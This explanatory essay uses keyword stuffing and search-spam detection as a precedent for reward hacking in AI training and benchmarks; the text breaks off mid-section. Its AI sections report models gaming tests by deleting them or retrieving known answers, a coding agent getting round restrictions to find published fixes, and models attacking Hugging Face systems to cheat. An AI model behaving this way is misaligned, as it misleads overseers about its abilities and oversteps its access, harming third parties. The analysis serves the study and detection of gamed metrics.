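# Keyword stuffing and search engine penalties as a precedent for detecting gamed metrics in AI training and evaluation

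## What keyword stuffing is and which AI scores can be gamed in the same way

Keyword stuffing means loading a web page, or the hidden tags in its code, with search terms so that a search engine ranks the page higher. It was among the first tricks for manipulating search results in the 1990s, as John Mueller of Google recalled in an exchange reported by the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable (2023). The trick worked because search engines cannot directly measure how useful a page is to the searcher, so they measure something easier that tends to accompany usefulness. Early engines used the words on the page.

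A proxy metric is a measurable score that stands in for the quality someone cares about. Gaming it means raising the score without improving that quality. AI developers use proxy metrics to train their models and to compare them with rivals, and a model can game a score much as a website owner does. Researchers call this reward hacking when the score is used in the model's own training or testing.

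### Ranking pages by counting words

WebCrawler, which went online in 1994, was one of the first search engines to index the full text of pages instead of only their titles. Its builder, Pinkerton, described how it scored pages in *Finding What People Want*. The program split each page into words, dropped the most common ones and weighted each remaining word by its frequency in the page divided by its frequency in a reference collection, so words that were common on the page but rare elsewhere weighed most. To answer a query, it multiplied each query word's weight in the page by its weight in the query, added up the products and divided the sum by the number of words in the query. It then ranked pages by the result.

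Pinkerton saw a weakness in this that didn't depend on anyone cheating. A page could contain the right words and still not be what the user wanted. Queries averaged 1.5 words, which gave the program little information. Six years later, the major engines still worked in a similar way. According to Search Engine Watch's *How Search Engines Rank Web Pages* (2000), they ranked pages by where the query words appeared, giving more weight to the title and opening paragraphs, and by how often those words occurred relative to the other words on the page.

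A simplified version of the frequency rule shows how easy the rule is to game. In this version, a page's score is the share of its words that match a one-word query, here "tortoise". One page is a 400-word guide to keeping tortoises that uses the word 12 times. The other is an advertisement for heat lamps, whose 100 words don't include "tortoise" until its owner adds it 25 times at the bottom.

| Page | Total words | Uses of "tortoise" | Score |
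|---|---|---|---|
| Care guide | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| Lamp advertisement, original | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Lamp advertisement, stuffed | 125 | 25 | 20% |

The advertisement now ranks first, though it contains no new information for a tortoise keeper. Four added copies of the word would have been enough, since 4 words out of 104 is 3.8%. Dividing by the word's frequency elsewhere, as WebCrawler did, would not have changed the ranking, because it scales both pages' scores by the same factor.

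Scoring of this kind also favours very short pages, even when nobody is trying to cheat. Brin and Page (1998), the founders of Google, reported that one major search engine had returned a page containing only a picture and a three-word insult for the query "Bill Clinton".

Visible repetition hurts the site owner because it irritates the visitors whom the ranking brings in. Hidden text avoids this problem. *Spam*, a section of a 2008 textbook on information retrieval, gives the example of sellers who want to rank for "maui golf real estate" and repeat the phrase many times in the same colour as the background. Visitors see blank space, but the indexing program reads the page's source code and counts every word, whatever its colour. The lamp seller could hide the 25 tortoises in the same way, and the advertisement would look exactly as it did before.

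Meta tags, fields in a page's code that describe the page to machines, were an even easier place to hide words because browsers do not display them. *Web Spam Taxonomy* lists them with the body text, title and web address among the fields that search engines matched against queries, often weighting each differently. In 2000, according to Search Engine Watch, HotBot and Infoseek gave a slight boost to pages with the query words in their meta tags, while Lycos did not read the tags. Brin and Page had already concluded that efforts to use such metadata had largely failed because site owners abused any text that users do not see.

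### What counts as stuffing today

Google's current spam policies define keyword stuffing as filling a page with "keywords or numbers in an attempt to manipulate rankings". The words often appear in a list or out of context. Google's examples include blocks of text naming every city a page is meant to rank for, and phrases repeated until they sound unnatural. A sample passage about free app store credit is written in more or less grammatical sentences but uses "app store" five times in fewer than sixty words. A separate rule covers hidden text, including white text on a white background and text with a font size of zero. It exempts hidden text that is useful to someone, such as menus that expand when clicked and descriptions for screen readers.

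Honest optimisation can raise the same word counts as keyword stuffing. Google's *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide* describes SEO as helping search engines understand a page and helping users find it. It advises writers to consider which words their readers will search for, since some people type "charcuterie" and others "cheese board". A shop that adds "cheese board" to its charcuterie page will match more queries, and it should, because the page answers them. A higher score is therefore not evidence of gaming unless the page fails to answer the queries it newly matches.

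That is harder to judge for a shop that must name its product often. Suppose a category page lists only "blue leather shoe", "red leather shoe", "green leather shoe" and so on. A third of its words would be "shoe", a higher share than "tortoise" had in the stuffed lamp advertisement. When someone asked Mueller about a case like this, he said that Google generally understands how category pages work, but he advised against being too repetitive because the result is awkward to read (Search Engine Roundtable, 2015). On another occasion, quoted by Practical Ecommerce, he was warier about shops that add a large block of text to improve their ranking. A keyword may occur several hundred times in such a block, and Google may then become more careful about how it ranks the page for that word.

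A rule that flagged every page above a 15% share would flag both the lamp seller and the shoe shop. The shoe shop would be a false positive, which is an honest item wrongly flagged. Google's definition avoids this by referring to the owner's purpose, but a program can only infer purpose from what is on the page.

### The scores that AI developers use

Several of the AI scores at issue are used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and score. The model produces an output, such as an answer to a question or a piece of code, and a program or another model assigns it a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make outputs with high rewards more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. The algorithm has only this number to work with. Gui (2026) points out in *Coding or Cheating?* that training therefore reinforces a behaviour that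 earns the reward in a way the designer did not intend, just as it would reinforce a real solution.

For an open-ended task such as giving advice, nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Developers instead show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer and fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model is a second model that gives any answer a number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, sets out the usual way of fitting it, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If two answers have rewards a and b, the probability that a person prefers the answer with reward a is

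e^a / (e^a + e^b).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A reward model can be gamed because it learns whatever went along with people's approval. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), mentions an authoritative tone and tidy formatting, which training can amplify because they are easier to produce than better content. These are probably the closest thing in AI to repeated keywords. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to how far the model has drifted from its original version. This discourages odd outputs that score highly, but it does not correct the reward model's mistakes.

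An LLM judge is a language model that grades texts or other models' outputs. It costs less than human graders and can supply both training rewards and test scores. Wang and colleagues observe that the target then becomes one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots and linguistic biases.

Unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the expected result, can also be gamed, although they look more reliable. To build a training task, developers typically take a real software project from before a bug was fixed, give the model a description of the bug, and run tests that failed before the fix and passed after it. If the tests pass, the bug counts as fixed. Gui lists known ways to pass without fixing the bug: changing or deleting the tests, writing code that recognises the test inputs, and ending the program early with a signal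 of success. On hard problems, nearly every frontier coding model that Gui tested tried to find the existing answer instead of working one out.

Public benchmarks are fixed sets of problems that developers use to compare their models, publishing the results. The score is meant to indicate how a model will do on problems outside the set. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes the connection to gaming through overfitting, in which a model does well on examples it has seen and poorly on new ones. In overfitting, the proxy is the score on a finite sample, while the real objective includes performance beyond that sample.

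Some of these failures resemble keyword stuffing more closely than others. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the score itself is flawed from those where the environment leaves open a way around the task, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. Stuffing visible text with keywords exploits a flawed score, because the scoring rule wrongly rewards repetition. A model that deletes a failing test exploits a flaw in the environment, which should have prevented the model from changing the test. The usual remedy in that case is to lock the test file, so search engines' experience with word counts is less useful there.

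### Goodhart's law and the proxy gap

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. The law is now usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", a wording that *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* traces to a 1996 work by Hoskin. *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes, 2024) applies the law directly to keyword stuffing. Matching words was a reasonable guide to relevance, but it became less reliable once search engines' use of it gave site owners a reason to supply the words.

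Wang and colleagues give this divergence a simple expression, the proxy gap:

proxy gap = true quality − measured score.

Suppose a model's code passes 95% of its tests but works on only 60% of the inputs users later give it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is 0.60 − 0.95, or −0.35, and the minus sign means that the score overstates how well the code works. A gap of the same size for every output would do little harm, since the best output would still rank first. The harm comes when the score ranks outputs in the wrong order, as it did with the lamp advertisement and the tortoise guide. According to the survey, reward hacking occurs when training systematically moves a model towards outputs that score higher but are worse.

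Some definitions are less strict. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) includes a policy for coding models that counts any approach as reward hacking if it earns a passing score without a correct, general solution. The practical test is whether the approach would work on unseen inputs. This definition works better than Google's wording when the gamer is a model, because nobody has to establish what the model was attempting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, uses the stricter sense, in which a reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, and reports a formal result that most practical rewards are hackable to some degree. The book recommends recording real measures of the task separately from the training reward. Since nobody observes true quality directly, the only way to estimate the proxy gap is a held-out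 check of this kind, which tests true quality and plays no part in training or ranking.

### Who does the gaming

A website owner who stuffs a page with keywords has something to gain, knows at least some of the rules and can weigh the risk of being caught. AI developers who want a high published score are in much the same position. They might train a model on a benchmark's own questions, or test many versions and publish only the best result, and they might stop if the likely harm from exposure outweighed the benefit of the score. Deepak P and colleagues class keyword stuffing as "adversarial Goodhart", the form of Goodhart's law in which other parties work against the measure for their own ends, and the label also fits these developers.

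The keyword-stuffing precedent fits a model in training less well. The optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent, so gaming can emerge without anyone choosing it. This may harm the developer, who has paid for a training run that taught the model the wrong thing. Threats and bad publicity have no obvious effect on this process, but changing the reward does.

The two settings have also begun to overlap, as site owners now try to game language models. Google now counts attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search results as spam, and *CHASE* (2026) describes automated methods that rewrite web pages to suit search engines built on language models.

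Search engines responded to keyword stuffing by building detectors to flag suspect pages and then lowering those pages in the rankings or removing them. An AI developer can similarly subtract reward from any output that a detector flags. But training then favours whatever escapes the flag, whether it is honest work or gaming that the detector misses. In the same way, a site owner whose page has dropped in the rankings can either improve the page or disguise the stuffing. Flagging and penalising may therefore not keep up with models or site owners that adapt to the detector.

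## Deciding whether to drop, limit or police a gamed signal

A search engine can respond to site owners gaming one of its ranking signals without catching them. It can drop the signal, so that faking it doesn't help a page rank, or limit it, so that faking more of it helps little. It can also keep the signal and police it by building a detector for the pages that abuse it.

Dropping a signal makes sense when it adds little to the other signals. Limiting it makes sense when it is informative in small amounts, as the first few uses of a word are. Policing takes the most work and has to continue as long as the signal is in use, so it makes sense mainly when the signal provides information that no other signal does.

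### The keywords meta tag

The keywords meta tag lists words that describe the page. The journalist Danny Sullivan told its history in an October 1, 2002 article, which ClickZ also ran as *Death of a Meta Tag*. Infoseek and AltaVista adopted the tag first, and by mid-1997 four of the seven major search engines read it.

| Search engine | Began using the tag | Stopped using it |
|---|---|---|
| Infoseek | Early 1996 | Closed in 2000 |
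| AltaVista | Early 1996 | July 2002 |
| Inktomi (through HotBot) | Mid-1996 | Still using it in October 2002 |
| Lycos | Mid-1997 | 1998 |
| Excite, WebCrawler, Northern Light | Did not use it | |
| Google, FAST | Did not use it | |

Abuse began within months. Johnson (1996), in *More ways to spam search engines?*, checked an advertising email whose senders boasted, correctly, of ranking first in AltaVista for "URL Announcements". Their page had keywords in its meta tags, in comments in the code and in ten false titles placed between two real ones. But it came only 15th in WebCrawler, and Johnson did not find it in Infoseek or on HotBot's first page of results. Infoseek and HotBot also read the keywords tag, so the tag alone probably doesn't explain the page's success in AltaVista.

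AltaVista's director of internet search, Jon Glick, told Sullivan that repetition and spam had made the tag an unreliable sign of a page's content and quality. By contrast, Inktomi's product marketing director, Ken Norton, said the company had never given the tag much weight but would keep it as long as tests showed that it improved results. Search Engine Watch's *This breaking news just in the meta keywords tag is still dead* (2009) reports that Yahoo continued to support the tag after Inktomi, and announced in October 2009 that it had stopped several months earlier.

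Google never used the tag to rank web pages. In September of that year, Google (2009) said that its web search disregarded the tag completely because site owners had so often filled it with irrelevant words that visitors never saw. The statement also mentions that Google "began disregarding" the tag many years earlier, which could suggest that it had once counted, but Sullivan's article is much closer to the events and reports that Google never added support for it.

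Google's statement gives an example of how site owners benefit when a search engine ignores the keywords tag. Bob copies words from his competitor Alice's keywords tag into his own and adds the name of her company, AliceCo. Alice has no reason to worry, because nothing in Bob's tag can affect the ranking, and Google does not have to decide whether Bob was cheating. Even spamming the tag does not change a page's position in Google, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Does Google Use The Meta Keywords Tag For Rankings?*.

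The search engines therefore abandoned this signal more than they policed it. They did police it somewhat. Johnson had heard in 1996 that some engines were already downgrading spammers, and site owners used to ask Sullivan how often they could repeat a word without being banned. Search Engine Land's *The Meta Keywords Tag Lives At Bing* reported that in 2011 Bing was reading the tag to find spammers rather than to reward pages. Frédéric Dubut of Bing explained in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Won't Rule Out Meta Keywords Tag Forever* that a good predictor of quality can become a good predictor of spam once spammers exploit it heavily. A filled-in tag would still be weak evidence of spam by itself, since many honest owners had followed the old advice to use one.

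Search engines lost little useful information by dropping the keywords meta tag, because an honest tag mostly repeated words already in the page's title and text. The engines that read the tag had already given it little weight.

### A reward that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI had a similar problem with a reward that gave higher scores to responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin". *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked the model for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time, but the words became even more common with GPT-5.4.

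"Nerdy", one of the optional personalities ChatGPT users could choose, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

OpenAI then looked for a cause in the training rewards. It compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with others written for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. This shows that training was pushing the model towards answers with goblins, though it does not isolate the effect of the word, because such answers are probably more playful in other ways too.

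The habit also spread to answers where the reward did not apply. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. According to OpenAI, a rewarded habit can carry over to other contexts, and later training then strengthens it if developers reuse the model's own outputs as examples. The company found many such examples in the data for GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

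OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. It could drop the reward without losing much because the reward served only an optional style. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the removal came too late for that model. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex, its coding tool, against mentioning them.

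The effects of a gamed signal are harder to undo in AI training than they were in search. Once AltaVista stopped reading the keywords tag, the words stuffed into it no longer affected rankings, even though they were still on the pages. But removing a faulty reward doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Someone who drops a training reward may therefore also have to clean the data that earlier models produced, or retrain the model.

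### Limiting the gain from repetition

Search engines had dropped the keywords tag, but they could not drop the words on the page, because without them an engine would have no direct way to tell which pages were about tortoises. They could, however, give repeated words less weight.

BM25, a ranking formula first used in the Okapi search system at City University in London, does this in a simple way. For each query word, with page length set aside, a page receives

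score = w × f × (k1 + 1) / (f + k1),

where f is the number of times the word occurs on the page and w is a weight that is higher for rarer words. The constant k1 controls how quickly extra uses stop mattering. With k1 = 1.2 and w = 1, the scores are as follows.

| Uses of the word | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 2.17 |

The first use of the word adds 1.00 to the score, the next nine together add 0.96, and the next ninety together add 0.21. The score stays below 2.2 however often the word appears.

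Even with this cap, the stuffed lamp advertisement would rank above the tortoise guide. The advertisement uses "tortoise" 25 times and scores 2.10, while the guide uses it 12 times and scores 2.00. The full formula also adjusts for page length, which would not change the order. But the cap reduces the advertisement's lead to 5%, whereas under the simple frequency rule its score was nearly seven times as high as the guide's.

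Other evidence can easily overturn a small lead. Suppose the user searches for "tortoise hibernation", both words carry the same weight, and the guide mentions hibernation once. The guide now scores 3.00, while the advertisement stays at 2.10. Under the simple frequency rule, the guide would have scored 3.25% (13 matching words out of 400), far behind the advertisement's 20%.

The lamp seller can respond by adding "hibernation" once, which raises the advertisement's score to 3.10 and puts it back in first place. Under BM25, using many different search terms a few times each raises the score more than repeating one term many times. Such a limit makes one form of gaming less effective, but the score still does not measure usefulness.

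In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, Brin and Page describe a similar cap in Google's prototype. The credit for a word rose in proportion to the number of uses at first, then levelled off until further uses added nothing. The program kept separate counts for titles, web addresses, large print, small print and the text of links. Brin and Page said they designed the ranking so that no single factor could have too much influence.

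An AI developer can limit part of a reward in the same way, for instance by giving no credit for examples after the third in an answer. This helps against padding within one answer, but it probably would not have helped much against the goblins, since a model can earn credit for a single goblin in every answer. OpenAI noted that one "little goblin" could be harmless, even charming, and that the habit became hard to miss only as the goblins multiplied across model generations. To limit a habit like that, a developer would have to count across many answers, but a reward usually scores one answer at a time.

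### Moving to a signal that is harder to fake

Capping word counts still left the site owner in control of every word on the page. Google's main addition was a signal that depended on other people's pages. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), by Page, Brin, Rajeev Motwani and Terry Winograd, presented PageRank as a way to measure the interest and attention people devote to web pages. PageRank treats a link somewhat like a citation in an academic paper, and a link from an important page counts for more.

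Brin and Page give the formula. If pages T1 to Tn link to page A, then

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)).

C(T1) is the number of links on page T1, so a page divides its influence among all the pages it links to. The constant d is usually 0.85. Since each page's score depends on the scores of the pages that link to it, a program starts with rough values and recalculates until they settle. Brin and Page describe a "random surfer" who keeps clicking on links but occasionally gets bored and jumps to a random page. Pages this surfer would visit often have a high PageRank.

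Google also used the text of links. Most search engines associated that text with the page that contained the link, but Google, like the earlier World Wide Web Worm, also associated it with the page the link pointed to. A page could then rank for "tortoise care" partly because other people had used those words in links to it.

The lamp seller could still game PageRank, though it was harder than repeating a word. Suppose a reptile society's page has a PageRank of 10 and contains 20 links, one of them to the tortoise guide. That link adds 0.85 × 10/20, or 0.425, to the guide's score. The lamp seller's advertisement has no such links, so the seller creates 100 new pages whose only link is to the advertisement. Nobody links to these pages, so each has the minimum score of 0.15 and adds 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275, to the advertisement's score. Together they add 12.75, and just four of them would be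 enough to outweigh the reptile society's link.

To manipulate search rankings, site owners built networks of pages, bought and exchanged links, and left links in the comment sections of other people's sites. *Ranking Billions of Web Pages Using Diodes*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, connects search spam with the millions of dollars in revenue at stake. It proposes a different ranking method and examines how well that method resists link manipulation.

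In 1998 Brin and Page had mentioned a possible defence, which was to give a starting score only to a chosen group of pages. In the standard formula every page starts with 0.15, even if nobody links to it, and the seller's 100 pages have nothing else to pass on. Without that starting score, the seller's pages would score zero and their links would add nothing. Brin and Page thought that a variation like this could make deliberate manipulation "nearly impossible". However, the seller could still try to buy a link from one of the chosen pages, and a useful new page would also score zero until a page with a score to pass on linked to it.

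Links were still an improvement over words alone. Search Engine Land's *Meta Keywords Tag 101* notes that stuffing the keywords tag worked better when search engines relied less on links. But using a signal that was harder to game did not end the need for policing. Google had to deal with link spam and kept acting against stuffed text, most famously in the 2003 update that site owners called Florida.

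### What dropping a signal costs when there is no better one

The price of dropping a signal depends on what is left without it. Suppose a search engine has to pick the better of two pages. With a particular signal, it picks correctly 85% of the time if both pages are honest, but only 30% of the time if one of them is gaming the signal. If g is the share of comparisons that involve gaming, the engine's overall accuracy is

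0.85 × (1 − g) + 0.30 × g = 0.85 − 0.55g.

If the engine's other signals would be 75% accurate on their own, the engine should drop the gamed signal once g exceeds 0.10/0.55, or about 18%. If it has no other signals and would have to guess, with 50% accuracy, it should keep the gamed signal until g exceeds 0.35/0.55, or about 64%.

Inktomi applied this kind of test when it kept the keywords tag for as long as the tag improved results. The test needs repeating because g changes. The longer a signal brings in visitors, the more site owners learn to fake it. Reinforcement learning can raise g within a single training run.

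Published AI scores raise the same question. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a public benchmark of software problems. The software company Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. At that rate, the score is weak evidence of how well the model would fix a bug that nobody has fixed before. An evaluator could switch to private problems, but someone has to write them and keep them secret.

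Rogero also gives an example from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of what the model could do. Setting aside a number like this prevents people from relying on it, but leaves them knowing less about a new model when they most need to know.

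### Blocking shortcuts in a coding task

Unit tests play roughly the role in AI training that links played in search. They are harder to fake than a reward model's score, because a confident tone might raise that score but can't make a test pass. Developers of coding models can hardly give tests up. They also can't limit them the way BM25 limits the weight of repeated words, because a pass-or-fail result has no repetition to cap. Their remaining option is to police gaming of the tests.

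The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes this problem in training a coding agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. The training tasks came from real software projects whose fixes were often available online. The team took the standard precaution of removing later changes from the agent's copy of each project, but as the agent became more capable during training, it found other ways to get the published fixes.

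Cutting off the network would have blocked these routes, but the agent also needed it for legitimate work such as installing software and reading documentation. Removing a tool has the same drawback as dropping a score. The team kept the network and added an automatic blocker for the forbidden uses.

The report plots the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, another benchmark of real software bugs, against training steps, with and without the blocker. In the run with the blocker, the agent's average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130, which the team interprets as a new ability to carry out long tasks. In the run without it, the agent learned to retrieve the answers. Rogero reproduces the curves as evidence that training reinforces successful cheating. Anyone who follows only the score during training could miss the cheating, because the score can rise whether the model is learning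 to program or to find answers.

After improving the blocker, the Qwen team read records of the agent's work and concluded that the changes had effectively eliminated the cheating. That is encouraging, but reviewers can only find tricks they recognise, and the agent had already come up with some that the team believed nobody had reported before.

Rogero argues that AI agents often escalate when developers close off one way to cheat. Some have looked for answers on the web, then for a test's source code on GitHub, then for copies on other sites. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. These examples come from different models and tests, so they do not show a single agent following the whole sequence. Unlike a keyword-stuffed page, which could mislead a search engine only through what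 the engine read on it, an agent with network access can attack the computers where the answers are kept.

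## Building a detector from the traces that gaming leaves

A search engine that keeps using a signal that some pages game has to identify those pages. It can look for clues in their wording, because text written for a ranking formula is often longer, more repetitive or less grammatical than text written for readers. A detector can measure these differences and flag the pages where they are large.

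Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, tried this on pages that Microsoft's MSN Search had collected in August 2004. They inspected a random sample of 17,168 English pages by hand and judged 2,364 (13.8%) to be spam, meaning pages made to rank well without being more useful to visitors. The share on the whole web was probably higher, because MSN Search already discarded some spam as it collected pages.

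### Length, titles and layout

Stuffing adds words, so the simplest feature is a page's length. Half of all pages had 281 words or fewer, and longer pages were more often spam. But in almost every length range most pages were not spam, so a rule against long pages would mainly penalize honest site owners. Site owners had a particular reason to cram keywords into titles, and title length was more informative. The median title had about five words. Pages with titles of 24 words or more were more likely than not to be spam, though only 1.2% of pages had a title that long.

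Some spammers ran words together, as in "freepictures" and "downloadvideo", to match queries typed without the space. This raised the average word length on their pages. The average across all pages was five characters. Half the sampled pages with an average of eight were spam, as were all those with an average of ten.

Another feature was the share of a page's code that consisted of visible words. In the sample, spam became more common as this share rose. Ntoulas and colleagues explain that many spam pages are made only for search engines, so their makers put little work into layout. Someone writing the rule from intuition alone might have assumed the opposite, because hidden keywords should make the share low on spam pages.

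### Why repeated text compresses well

The best single feature was how much a page shrank when gzip, a common compression program, reduced its size. Gzip replaces a repeated passage with a short reference to an earlier copy. Suppose a page contains the phrase "tortoise heat lamp" ten times in a row. With its spaces the phrase takes up 19 characters, so the ten copies take up 190. The program can store the first copy in full and replace each of the other nine with an instruction to copy the previous 19 characters. If an instruction takes as much room as three characters, the result is

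19 + 9 × 3 = 46 characters.

The compression ratio is the original size divided by the compressed size, here 190/46, or 4.1. By contrast, the sentence "Tortoises bask in the morning and look for shade by noon" has no long repeated passage, so this method would save nothing. Real pages fall in between, partly because their layout code repeats. The median page had a ratio of 2.1, and 70% of the sampled pages with a ratio of 4.0 or more were spam.

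Even so, a detector that used only the compression ratio found 660 of the 2,364 spam pages, or 27.9%, because most spam was not repetitive enough to stand out. A legitimate page can also compress well. The shoe shop's category page repeats most of every line, and the compression ratio doesn't measure whether that repetition is useful to shoppers.

### Common words and likely sequences

A list of keywords contains few words like "the" and "of", because people seldom type them into a search box. On the median page, the 200 most common English words made up 38% of the text. Pages where these words made up much less of the text were more often spam.

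A site owner can defeat this measure by adding "the" many times. Ntoulas and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the 500 most common words appeared on the page. A page containing only the word "a" would score 100% on the first measure but 0.2% on the second. The median page contained 13% of the 500 words. Spam was far more frequent among the few pages that contained 75% or more, perhaps because their makers had copied in large parts of a dictionary.

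Neither measure takes account of word order, so random words in the right proportions would pass both. Checking the grammar of every page would have taken too much computing power. The researchers instead looked at n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words, and asked how common each page's sequences were in the whole collection. If a page contains k sequences with probabilities P1 to Pk, its score is

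−(1/k) × (log P1 + log P2 + … + log Pk).

A four-word page, for example, has two three-word sequences. If one accounts for 1 in 1,000 of all the sequences in the collection and the other for 1 in 100,000, the natural logarithms are −6.9 and −11.5, and the page scores 9.2, their average with the sign reversed. Rarer sequences give a higher score. Dividing by k prevents length alone from raising the score.

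Spam was more common at both ends of this scale. Pages of random words scored high because they contained sequences that hardly anyone else writes. Low scores probably came from pages that repeated stock phrases. Pages that aren't spam usually mix common sequences with rarer ones.

A second version of the score uses the probability of the last word of a sequence, given the words before it. "New York City" may be rare among all three-word sequences, but "City" is likely to follow "New York". This version needs more computing power, but it comes closer to measuring whether the text reads like English.

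### Combining the features in a decision tree

Ntoulas and colleagues combined these features with others, including whether the page contained phrases such as "privacy policy". They also reused eight features from *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, an earlier study by three of the same researchers, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork. It found that spam sites often had long addresses full of dashes, dots and digits, and that the pages within each site varied little in length.

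A program then used the hand-labelled pages to build a decision tree, which works like a flow chart. Each test compares one feature of a page with a threshold, and the result leads either to another test or to a verdict of spam or not spam. The program chooses the features and thresholds that best separate the two groups and puts the most useful tests first. The published tree first tests whether a page's score for five-word sequences is above 13.73. If it isn't, the tree tests how many of the 1,000 most common words the page contains, and classifies the page as not spam if it has 62 or fewer.

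Because the tests run in order, the result of one can change how another feature is interpreted. For instance, very common word sequences can be a sign of repetitive spam, but they may mean little on a page with only a handful of words.

To test the tree on pages it had not learned from, the researchers split the sample into ten parts, built a tree from nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this with each of the other parts as the test. They also tried two ways of combining ten trees. In bagging, each tree learns from a different random selection of the pages and has one vote. In boosting, the training for each new tree gives more weight to the pages that earlier trees got wrong, and the trees' votes have different weights.

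| Detector | Spam found (of 2,364) | Recall | Honest pages flagged (of 14,804) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | 1,940 | 82.1% | 364 (2.5%) |
| Ten trees, bagging | 1,995 | 84.4% | 193 (1.3%) |
| Ten trees, boosting | 2,037 | 86.2% | 199 (1.3%) |

The boosted trees found about three times as much spam as the compression ratio did alone. Their precision, the share of flagged pages that were spam, was 91.1%.

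Even a false positive rate of 1.3% produces many errors at the scale of the web. The full collection held about 57 million English pages, so if the sample was typical, the best detector would have flagged roughly 660,000 honest pages.

Precision also depends on how common gaming is. Suppose an AI developer had an equally good detector and only 1% of the model's outputs were gamed. Out of 10,000 outputs, the detector would find 86 of the 100 gamed ones and flag about 130 honest ones, so 60% of its flags would be wrong. A developer who plans to act on flags needs an estimate of how common gaming is as well as the detector's test results.

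### The Florida update

In mid-November 2003, Google changed its rankings more abruptly than ever before. Members of WebmasterWorld, a forum for site owners, named such changes in the style of hurricanes and called this one Florida. Search Engine Roundtable's *The Guardian Says the Google Florida Update Happened in 2004, Not 2003* (2007) traces the name to a thread begun on November 14, while other accounts date the change itself to November 15 or 16.

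Pages that had been near the top of the results for years disappeared. StepForth, a firm that helped other companies' sites rank, had been sixth in Google for "search engine placement". According to its diary, *Google's Florida Shake Up* (2003), its site fell below 1,000th place and a month later had recovered only to around 50th. The firm believed Google was trying to weed out abuses such as titles and link text stuffed with keywords.

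Site owners soon found what looked like a way to see the old rankings. Search Engine Watch's *Google Dance Syndrome Strikes Again* (2003) credits the discovery to Daniel Brandt of the website Google Watch and demonstrates it with a search for "laptop rentals". In Google, a minus sign before a word excludes pages that contain it. No page about laptop rentals contained the made-up word "dhdhdhdhdh", so excluding it should have changed nothing. But the search with the exclusion listed mostly businesses that rented out laptops, and in the ordinary search those businesses were gone, replaced mostly by university pages about laptop programmes for students.

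Many people concluded that Google was applying a filter to ordinary searches and that adding the made-up word switched it off. On November 22, about a week after the update, the forum member Kackle (2003) published instructions for mapping this supposed filter in *Update Florida*. Kackle claimed that Google had a secret dictionary of keywords and lowered the ranking of pages that were too heavily optimised for them. He or she advised site owners to search for each of their keywords twice, with and without the made-up word. If the results differed sharply, Kackle wrote, the keyword was in the dictionary, and site owners should use it less when they rewrote their pages.

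Others tried to find out how much repetition was too much. In Kackle's thread, a member called Brenda_J reported that her page had vanished from the results for a phrase that made up only 1.4% of its text. She reduced it further, and the page rose for two similar phrases but stayed outside the top 500 for the original one. She inferred that Google had put a lasting penalty on the page. Another member thought the filter ran anew with each search but used data that Google updated monthly, which would look much like a lasting penalty to a site owner. A third reported that pages seemed safe with keywords at 10% to 24% of the text, as long as the words were not next to each other.

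If these reports are accurate, no single limit on keyword frequency can explain them, since a page at 1.4% fell while others at over 10% did not. A filter that combined several features, as the decision tree later did, could still explain them. But each owner was changing one page while Google was still adjusting its results, so even a careful experiment could mislead. By December 12, superscript (2003) was writing in *Google's Florida Update* that weeks of theorising had led nowhere and that the dictionary idea was already "past history".

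### Rival theories and no official account

*Google's "Florida" Update*, by WebWorkshop's owner, Phil Craven, describes several explanations that were circulating besides the filter, and the problems with each.
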